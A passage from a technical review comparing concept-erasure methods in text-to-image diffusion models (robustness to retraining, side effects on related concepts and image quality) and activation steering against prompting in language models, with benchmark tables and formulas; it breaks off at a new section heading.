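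Aladawi and colleagues also propose a treatment for models that have already been edited. It continues the erasure for 100 steps, but removes from each update the directions that matter for visually similar things, such as pearls and ping-pong balls in the case of golf balls. For ESD-u, this delayed the return of golf balls to 200 to 250 images and kept Van Gogh just below the threshold, at 28.6%. It made no difference for golf balls after ESD-x. The projection constrains only these 100 steps, so later training can still move the weights in any direction, although Aladawi and colleagues describe the protection as guaranteed.

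Training on pictures of the concept is a harder test. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of this training on Van Gogh's style, the style was absent from only 1.5% to 18.5% of images from ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SPM, which adds small adapters. Pruning, which had resisted adversarial prompts best on SDXL-Turbo, gave little protection here. With the paper's own method, the share of images without the style fell from 99% to zero. The authors say this could be useful if a developer later needs the concept back.

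AdvUnlearn's erasure survived much better. The style was absent from 92% of images before the added training and 72.5% after it. That training changed only the U-Net. If the test used AdvUnlearn's usual version, which edits the text encoder, the edit stayed in place, and the U-Net had to learn to connect Van Gogh's style with whatever embedding the edited encoder gave his name.

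## Audits of side effects on other concepts and on image quality

Edits that resist recovery, such as gradient ascent and STEREO, often do a lot of damage elsewhere. An edit can weaken concepts related to its target, leave visible flaws in images, or change parts of an image that should have stayed the same. FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions easily miss such damage, so several research groups have designed audits to find it.

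### Related concepts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts grouped by how they relate to the concept being erased. When "cat" is erased, the paraphrases "kitten" and "tabby" should disappear too, similar animals such as the lynx should survive, and a house should not change. Other groups pair artists with similar artists, goldfish with guppies, and the sun with the moon. Amara and colleagues applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated ten images per prompt with more than ten prompts per concept, and used CLIP to check what the images showed. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept after "cat" was erased.

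| | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | Lynx | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 84 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 75 | 42 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 18 | 69 | 45 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 19 | 74 | 77 | 100 |

Receler removed cats under every name but also removed lynxes and panthers. UCE kept most of the panthers but still generated a cat almost half the time. AdvUnlearn, which normally retrains the text encoder, suppressed "tabby" but not "kitten", so its edit seems to have covered only some words for the animal.

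Adding tigers and panthers to the list of protected concepts helped preserve animals similar to cats, but cats, the target of the edit, gradually reappeared as the list grew. Amara and colleagues show this only in example images. CASE's formula predicts the reappearance, since any overlap between the target and a protected concept survives the edit.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) reports a larger audit, with 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". Erasing "car" should remove every kind of car and leave the other 78 objects unaffected. The last column of the table shows how often the second object in a two-object prompt, such as a blue couch and a potted plant, took on the attribute of the first. All figures are percentages measured with CLIP.

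| | Target and its variants | Other objects | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The damage was greatest for objects close to the target. Erasing "cup" lowered the rate for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% across the four methods tested. Erasing a broad category barely worked. When the target was "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in at least 91% of images, compared with 96% before the edit.

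#### How far the damage spreads

To map the damage, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time by redirecting it to the empty prompt, then generated 500 images of every concept. If $G_0(j)$ is the share of images in which a classifier lists concept $j$ among its top five guesses before the edit, and $G_e(j)$ the share after concept $e$ has gone, the damage is

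$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j).$$

These values form a graph in which each link shows how much erasing one concept harms another. Nearly all the strong links connected concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer spaniel harmed other dog concepts but hardly affected trucks or churches.

The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small housing for bells on a roof. The original model drew them correctly only about 60% of the time, versus nearly 100% for most others. Erasing almost any concept, even "Taylor Swift" or "nudity", made its images of them worse. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the weak concepts were the bell cote and the projector. An audit that tests only concepts the model draws well would miss this kind of damage, though two weak concepts per model are too few to establish a rule.

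Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry alone. How reliably the model drew each concept before the erasure may also matter.

Saha and colleagues' averages are hard to reconcile with such local damage. Most of the 78 other objects have little to do with the target, yet their average fell by 25 to 39 percentage points, whereas houses stayed at 100% in EraseBench. The difference may be because Saha and colleagues' prompts specify up to three attributes, so an edited model can fail by drawing the right object in the wrong colour. Nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same edited models to test this.

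### Choosing a replacement

Many methods redirect the target to a replacement concept, and the choice of replacement affects everything nearby. The UCE formula for a single concept shows why. If all embeddings have length 1 and the stabilising term $\lambda$ is zero, a neighbour $x$ of the target $c$ moves by a distance of

$$\lVert Mx-x\rVert=(c\cdot x)\,\lVert c^*-c\rVert=(c\cdot x)\sqrt{2-2\,c\cdot c^*}.$$

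For a neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 to the target, the distance is 0.85 if the replacement $c^*$ is unrelated to the target. It falls to 0.54 if the replacement's similarity to the target is 0.6, and to 0.27 if it is 0.9. A closer replacement therefore does less damage, but one that is too close fails to remove the target because the two concepts are nearly the same.

Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for a target in each of five groups. A synonym did the least damage but barely erased the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In every group, the best replacement was a sibling concept, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck.

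Their method, AGE, searches for the replacement $c_t$ automatically:

$$\min_\theta\max_{c_t}\;\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c_t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2$$

The training lowers this sum while the search for $c_t$ raises it. The first term is large when the replacement looks different from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second term is large for the concepts the edit has damaged most, which tend to be closely related to the target. For nudity, the search selected concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

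Bui and colleagues then erased five of ten object classes at once and checked the other five. AGE removed the targets from 95.7% of images, and the classifier still recognised the other classes in 95.6% of their images. MACE and Concept Ablation erased slightly more (97.6% and 96.8%), but recognition of the other classes fell to 72.8% and 66.5%. The ten classes have little in common, so erasing several at once seems to cause damage that spreads further than erasing one.

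*SELECT* (2025) also reports a better balance when it replaces fixed choices such as "sky" with siblings. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) instead uses the broader category, and a sibling only when no clear category exists. Amara and colleagues tried broader categories too, redirecting Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat to "internet meme", but saw no consistent improvement, which fits Bui and colleagues' finding that siblings work best.

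### Protecting the neighbours

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build the protection of neighbours into the edit itself. Their method, NLCE, searches a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, for concrete, well-known concepts similar to the target. It then changes the keys and values of cross-attention with the matrix

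$$P=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_NP_F,$$

where $P_F$ projects onto the target's directions and $P_N$ onto its neighbours', with weights that favour the main directions. The term with $\beta$ removes the target. The term with $\gamma$ takes the part just removed and adds back whatever lies along the neighbours' directions.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with target $u=(1,0)$, neighbour $n=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\beta=\gamma=1$, the target becomes $Pu=(0.36,0.48)$. This equals $0.6\,n$, a weaker version of the neighbour, so the matrix in effect redirects the target to its neighbour. The neighbour itself becomes about $(0.22,1.09)$, and its similarity to its original direction is 0.90, compared with 0.80 after plain projection.

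Two further stages of NLCE work inside the denoiser on each image. They find the places that still attend to the target's words, reduce that attention, and set the features there to zero. Shi and colleagues tested the method on dog breeds and flowers, which have many close neighbours. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target and the remaining classes, in percent, after erasing the bluetick (a hunting dog), the alpine sea holly (a spiky blue flower), or ten dog breeds at once. The unedited model scores 100 throughout.

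| | Bluetick | Other breeds | Sea holly | Other flowers | Ten breeds | Remaining breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0 | 45.6 | 4 | 58.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| ESD-x | 12 | 67.1 | 4 | 69.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 |
| UCE | 0 | 56.7 | 0 | 61.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| RECE | 0 | 73.3 | 0 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| AdaVD | 0 | 60.8 | 0 | 70.7 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| NLCE | 0 | 75.9 | 0 | 82.1 | 26.8 | 91.9 |

Four of these methods removed both single targets completely, so their retention figures are directly comparable, and NLCE has the highest. RECE, which in effect edits the input, did less harm to other concepts than AdaVD when removing the bluetick but more when removing the sea holly. The target figures for single classes are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each was measured on only 25 images. If so, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

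When erasing ten breeds, NLCE preserved the other breeds far better than the other methods did, but it still generated an erased breed in more than a quarter of the images. It also preserved more of the other breeds than when it erased only one, probably because its multi-concept version acts only when it detects a target in the prompt. This check protects the other breeds but could miss a prompt that describes a target without naming it.

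### Flaws in the picture

A recognisable lynx can still have misshapen legs or a smeared face, so Amara and colleagues scored pictures of related concepts with a model trained on human ratings. A higher score means fewer visible flaws. Erasing "cat" lowered the score from the unedited model's 87.7 to between 72 and 75 for UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Erasing "lock" lowered it from 85.2 to 78.9 for UCE, the best result, and to 66.2 for AdvUnlearn, the worst. Eleven people compared pictures from UCE with the originals, and they tended to prefer the quality of the originals and found fewer distortions in them.

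#### What UnlearnCanvas measures

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how an edit can produce such flaws while scoring well on *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a standard benchmark with 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. *UnlearnCanvas* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these combinations and trained classifiers to recognise them. Its prompts take the form "An image of horses in Van Gogh style".

When a model is made to unlearn horses, unlearning accuracy is the share of horse prompts for which the classifier no longer detects a horse in the image. In-domain retain accuracy measures whether the model can still draw other objects, and cross-domain retain accuracy measures whether it can still produce the styles. Papers often report the average of the three. None of them measures image quality directly, so a grey smear in place of a horse counts as successful unlearning.

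Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that such smears were common when SAeUron and similar methods scaled the target's features. After SAeUron's edit at a typical strength, 28% of the activation values lay outside the model's normal range. Some activation vectors also reached a length of 1,000, compared with a normal length of around 100. The later layers had never received inputs like these in training.

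Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron leaves out the step that adds back the reconstruction error. If their tests also left it out, part of this shift could come from imperfect reconstruction.

The same autoencoders were good at locating the target, so Cassano and colleagues kept them for detection and stopped scaling the features. If $M$ is the set of positions where the target's features are unusually active, their method replaces the activation at each of these positions with one from a random position outside $M$:

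$$x'_{i}=x_{j}\quad\text{for } i\in M,\quad j\notin M\text{ chosen at random}$$

The method replaces the patches where it detects an object, along with a margin of one patch around them. A horse's patches, for example, might become copies of the surrounding grass. Without the margin, unlearning accuracy with SAeUron's autoencoder fell from 85% to 49%, because information about the object spreads into neighbouring patches.

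The table shows results, in percent, for erasing objects. The last column is the share of images in which a vision-language model detected artifacts, which was 2% for unedited images. G-SAE is an autoencoder trained with labels, and SEOT edits the text embeddings.

| | Unlearning | Other objects | Styles | Average | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
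| SAeUron, patch replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, patch replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE, patch replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 64.1 | – |
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 56.1 | – |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 | – |
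| SEOT | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 67.2 | – |

The best average, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia, the strongest earlier autoencoder-based method, but only about one point above SalUn. The reduction in artifacts is much larger, and it is larger still in human ratings than in the vision-language model's. In a sample of 150 images, human judges found artifacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's images and 10% of those made with patch replacement.

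Cassano and colleagues argue that patch replacement keeps activations within the model's normal range, since the model itself produced every vector. But normal vectors can still form an unusual arrangement, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a field. Between 15% and 23% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had artifacts. With SAeUron's autoencoder, replacement barely helped when the target was dogs (from 57% to 53%) and made no difference for humans. Replacement also did not make the erasure more robust. After an attack with adversarial words, unlearning accuracy was 28% with replacement and 34% with SAeUron's original method.

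*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* also reports severe damage from SAeUron, this time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron erased the targets from every image, but its mean CLIP score fell to 14.1, compared with 25.8 for the unedited model. STEREO erased them from 96% of images and scored 24.7, so strong suppression alone doesn't explain the drop in SAeUron's score.

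### Changes in the wrong place

Saha and colleagues found a different problem with prompts that contained two objects. After they erased "bench", the word "wooden" remained in the prompt and the model applied it to the bird. The model applied adjectives to the wrong object in 35% of images before editing and in 52% to 61% afterwards. Some increase is expected, because an adjective whose noun has been erased must either attach to something else or have no effect.

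Shi and colleagues looked for the same problem with people. Their prompts asked for two celebrities in one picture, and the edit was meant to remove only one of them, the target. With every method in the table, the target appeared in at most 2% of images, but the results for the second person were very different.

| | Where the edit acts | Second celebrity recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | The whole picture | 15–39% |
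| RECE | Every token of the prompt | 20–47% |
| UCE | Every token of the prompt | 57–59% |
| AdaVD | Mainly tokens similar to the target | 73–84% |
| GLoCE | Image features that match the target | 95% |
| NLCE | The prompt's keys and values, then the target's region | 93–97% |

The ranges cover three different targets. ESD-u and GLoCE both work inside the denoiser, but ESD-u did the most harm and GLoCE was among the least harmful, because GLoCE acts more selectively.

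#### Several people in one picture

Embedding arithmetic changes everyone in a picture in the same way. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, who developed the technique, measured this effect and proposed a remedy in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (October 2026). For each method, they generated 4,500 images of two to four people in 30 occupations, using FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

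Their new method, Spatially Gated Steering (SGS), begins with a few ordinary denoising steps. A small network then reads the denoiser's self-attention maps and predicts a mask $M_i$ for each person. SGS assigns each person a gender and race at random, shifts the pooled embedding accordingly, and runs the denoiser once more for each person. With $v$ for the unedited prediction and $v_i$ for the one with person $i$'s shift, it combines them as

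$$v'=v+\lambda\sum_i M_i\odot(v_i-v).$$

Each shift therefore affects only the part of the picture where that person appears. SGS applies the shifts during six of FLUX's 21 steps and then lets the model finish normally.

In the table, diversity is again an entropy from 0 to 1, but here it covers gender and race within each image. A value of 1 means the people are as mixed as their number allows. Imbalance compares racial groups across all the images, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means everyone belongs to one group.

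| | FLUX: diversity | FLUX: imbalance | FLUX: CLIP score | SD 3.5: diversity | SD 3.5: imbalance | SD 3.5: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.52 | 0.75 | 32.1 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 32.5 |
| Embedding arithmetic | 0.29 | 0.08 | 23.6 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 32.3 |
| SGS | 0.79 | 0.30 | 31.8 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 32.4 |

Embedding arithmetic nearly equalised the racial groups across the whole collection, but it made the people within each image more alike. One image might show four Black women and the next four white men. SGS made the people within each image more diverse and still reduced the overall imbalance by at least half.

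SGS assigns the groups at random, which almost guarantees a high diversity score. If every assignment succeeded, the expected score would be about 0.85 for these numbers of people, and SGS comes close to that. Its CLIP score hardly fell, which is more informative than the high diversity score. Human raters judged the SGS pictures more diverse than the unedited ones in 88% of comparisons and had no clear overall preference between the two.

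The comparison is less fair on image quality. Embedding arithmetic's CLIP score dropped sharply on FLUX but not on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which may mean that its strength was set too high for FLUX. SGS takes 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8 for a picture of three people, and it finds people less reliably in crowded scenes. It also changes people whom the prompt describes explicitly, as in "four male doctors".

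In SGS, an input-side edit still determines what changes, and only the limit on where the change applies comes from inside the denoiser. The harm to other people in the picture therefore comes from applying the same shift everywhere, and a mask can prevent it while keeping the shift.

### Harm at equal suppression

The audits don't show that either input-side or internal edits consistently do less harm when suppression is equal. In EraseBench, AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, can reasonably be compared with MACE, which mainly edits the denoiser, because paraphrased prompts still produced the erased concept at almost the same rate with both. For animals, that rate was 39% with AdvUnlearn and 38% with MACE, and the two methods preserved similar animals about equally well (64% and 66%). For artists, the rate was 37% with both, but AdvUnlearn preserved only 27% of similar artists'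 styles, compared with 49% for MACE.

UCE, which is in effect an input-side edit, did the least harm to other concepts in one audit and the most in another. In Saha and colleagues' audit, it suppressed targets about as well as MACE and ESD and kept 67% of the other objects, compared with 56% for MACE and 54% for ESD. On UnlearnCanvas, it suppressed targets as well as G-SAE with patch replacement but kept only 39% of the other objects, compared with 96% for G-SAE. UCE's settings and its list of protected concepts probably matter more than where the edit is made. Across the audits, the choice of replacement, the protection of neighbouring concepts and the selectivity of the edit made larger and more consistent differences than its location.

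Run-time edits to embeddings are the hardest to judge, because neither EraseBench nor Saha and colleagues' audit includes one. SEOT's high retention on UnlearnCanvas means little because it erased only 23% of its targets. In the CASE experiments, SAFREE suppressed nudity and artists' styles about as well as MACE on ordinary prompts, but it did less harm than MACE when suppressing nudity and more when suppressing styles.

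Most audits run each method once, at its recommended setting, so a weak edit can look harmless. On FLUX.1-dev, Lee and colleagues found that UCE barely changed the CLIP score on everyday captions (30.9, against 30.8 without an edit), but adversarial prompts still produced nudity 65% of the time. Concept Ablation reduced that rate to 12%, with a CLIP score of 30.2. A combined score, such as the one in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, makes methods easier to rank but can't show which would do less harm at the same level of suppression. Plotting suppression against damage at several edit strengths would allow that comparison, and Gaintseva and colleagues include such plots for MidSteer.

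Comparing the side effects of two methods is fair only if both suppress the target equally, including when prompts describe it without naming it. In EraseBench, ESD and AdvUnlearn both reduced named artists' styles to about 15%. ESD looked less harmful because it kept more of the similar artists' styles (40% versus 27%), but it also erased the target less thoroughly. When prompts described the erased style without naming the artist, ESD still produced it 62% of the time, compared with 37% for AdvUnlearn.

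## Language models: prompting compared with activation steering

In comparisons with activation edits, prompting does much better in language models than in image models. The two cases are not quite parallel, because a prompt acts differently on a language model.

A language model uses a fixed table to convert each token into a vector. Every layer then updates these vectors, partly through attention, which adds information from earlier tokens. As the model generates its answer, every layer attends to the prompt again for each new token. There is no separate encoder, so adding a sentence to the prompt changes the activations for every token that follows. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, the prompt's embeddings are fixed before the denoiser starts. FLUX.1 falls between the two because its denoiser keeps updating the text tokens' vectors.

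Training probably matters more than this difference in design. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, whereas image models mostly learn from captions. Plain instructions to leave something out fail even in FLUX.2 Klein, which encodes its prompts with a language model.

### AxBench

Much of the recent work builds on *AxBench*, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). The task is to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the model is prompted to include references to programming constructs when it answers the user's question, "How can I make a cake?" An activation edit has to produce those references when the model is given only the question.

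A second language model judges each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the request ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer full of programming terms that only touches on cake scores $3/(1/2+1+1/2)=1.5$. If it ignores the cake altogether, it scores 0.

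Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma-2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). Prompting scored 0.89 on average. Among the methods they classed as steering, a trained vector called ReFT-r1 did best, with an average of 0.54. The difference of means averaged 0.24 and sparse autoencoders averaged 0.17. LoReFT, which they counted as fine-tuning although it edits activations, scored 0.74.

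The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it was poor at producing text that contained one. Cassano and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and editing when using autoencoders in image models.

Better labels can improve the autoencoders' results. Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports matching features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and choosing a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. The procedure keeps only the best-matching features, so it shows only that some features steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the models were trained to follow instructions.

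Prompting still outperformed activation steering on larger models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of answers with and without the target concept. On Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, the vector scored 1.27 and prompting scored 1.55.

### Imitating a prompt

If a prompt works by changing activations, one can measure the change and try to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took an answer $y$ that a model had written under a steering prompt $x'$. They ran it through the model again after the plain prompt $x$, and compared the activations $h_i$ at each token:

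$$\Delta_i=h_i(x',y)-h_i(x,y)$$

Ordinary activation steering applies the same change at every token, $\Delta_i=\alpha z$. In contrast, the measured effect of a prompt asking for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. The strongest changes came at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either sycophantic or neutral.

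Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing styles on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Steering worked well on both models for bullet points and a formal tone. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the least successful styles. Subbiah and colleagues point out that rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. A constant vector is applied with the same strength throughout the line, which may help explain why some styles are hard to steer.

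Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction $z$ but calculates its strength separately for each token:

$$h_i'=h_i+\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h_i+b)\,z$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if $w\cdot h_i+b$ is $-0.4$, the token's activation stays the same. If it is 1.5, the activation moves by $1.5\,\alpha z$. PSR uses $w$ to determine where to act and $z$ to determine what to add. It trains both, along with $b$, until the activations match those that the prompt produced. A-PSR does this in all layers. CASteer's selective version works in much the same way in image models, but uses one vector both to detect the concept and to edit it.

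The table gives AxBench scores for layer 20 concepts. All the methods below the difference of means trained on the activations that prompting produces.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| A-PSR | 0.87 | 1.12 |

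A-PSR beat prompting on both models, but its variable strength accounts for only part of the gain. On the 9B model, most of the improvement over the difference of means came from training on the prompt's activations, and some came from editing every layer. Varying the strength made no difference for edits to a single layer but added 0.07 for edits to every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers partly correct an edit of constant strength, making its pattern more like the prompt's.

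Prompting did better than activation steering on some precise instructions. On a test of formatting rules, Gemma-2 9B followed 86% of them when they were in the prompt and 72% with A-PSR. Some rules contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction cannot specify. Combining the prompt with a one-layer PSR edit raised the figure to 93%, with almost no loss of coherence.

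### A wider count of side effects

AxBench checks only whether an answer is relevant and fluent, so a method could score well while making the model worse at arithmetic or easier to misuse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope to look for such damage. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models with 500 concepts.

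SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the concept appears, and eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues compare each score at steering strength $f$ with the unsteered model's and divide by the length of the scale, $s_j$:

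$$D(f)=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(f)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the average score on metric $j$, with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

No activation steering method increased concept expression more than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Compared with the unsteered 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the two-point scale and caused an average degradation of 0.12.

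Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A-PSR can still express a concept more strongly than prompting, so it may be the better choice for someone willing to accept the damage.

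The next table shows part of the trade-off on Gemma-2 2B, for 50 concepts. Relevance and fluency are again scored from 0 to 2. The last column shows what share of the improvement in overall AxBench score remained when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
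| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Prompting, fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 79% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 46% |

RePS and prompting are the easiest to compare because they added about the same amount of the concept. RePS reduced relevance by more than four times as much as prompting did. The wording of the prompt also mattered. In the first row, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The fixed sentence used for every concept in the second row added less of the concept and reduced relevance more.

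Most methods added about as much of the concept in other languages as in English, but they reduced relevance more. Testing only in the training language would therefore underestimate how much steering can reduce relevance.

A-PSR was trained to copy prompting but had greater side effects, possibly because it ran at a higher strength than it was trained for. The table's results use $\alpha=2$, while Heyman and Vandeputte suggest training with $\alpha=1$ when a concept is fully present. If SteerScope's training followed that suggestion, A-PSR's steering was about twice as strong as the prompting effect it was trained to copy. This would also explain why it added more of the concept than prompting did.

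For every method with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the strength increased. Strong edits in image models can push activations outside their normal range, and something similar may happen in language models. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. On Gemma-2 2B, steering toward some concepts slightly raised scores on a general knowledge test, but steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or made the scores worse. This suggests that the steering directions overlapped with whatever the test measures.

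Adjustable strength is also the main remaining advantage of steering. A user can ask for "a little more" of something in a prompt but can't set the strength numerically, whereas a steering vector can be scaled up gradually until the side effects become too large. Activation methods trained on examples of the desired answers usually offered a better trade-off between the intended effect and side effects than directions calculated from averages.

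GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores for concept, relevance and fluency. In an earlier check for AxBench, its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.57 between human raters. It was therefore about as reliable as a single human rater, which is enough for averages over hundreds of concepts but not for small differences.

### Can one predict the side effects?

Testing every behaviour after every edit takes a lot of compute. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, affect one another when steered, and then tried to predict these effects without steering. They used Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

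For each behaviour that they could steer reliably, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. The cross-effect $M_{ij}$ is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score as steering towards behaviour $i$ gets stronger.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser.

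The effects were often asymmetric. On the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. Bui and colleagues found a milder asymmetry between concepts in image models.

Developers sometimes check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This measure is symmetric, so it can't show whether steering one behavior affects a second more than steering the second affects the first. The best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in these cross-effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction did not reliably indicate that an edit would leave refusal unchanged.

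Ong and colleagues instead represent each behaviour with two vectors. The steering vector $v_i$ describes how to produce the behaviour, and a probe $r_j$, trained on ordinary text, describes how to recognise it a few layers later. A matrix $W$, also learned from ordinary text, estimates how a change passes through the layers in between. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

The effect of steering A on B can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of steering B on A. For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, with steering vectors $v_A=(1,0)$ and $v_B=(0,1)$ and probes $r_A=(1,-0.5)$ and $r_B=(0.5,1)$. Steering each behaviour raises its own score by 1. Steering A also raises B by $v_A\cdot r_B=0.5$, but steering B lowers A by 0.5, because $v_B\cdot r_A=-0.5$. The steering vectors are perpendicular, so checking their similarity would predict no effect in either direction.

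Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Effect size was harder to predict. Some behaviours change easily whatever one steers, and using each behaviour's average sensitivity identified the largest effects better than the method did. The method is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for replacing the tests.

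These cross-effects occur even when only one steering vector is applied at a time. When Subbiah and colleagues combined vectors for up to four writing styles, each style weakened as they added more vectors, and all four ways of combining them involved a trade-off with coherence.

### Removing a concept

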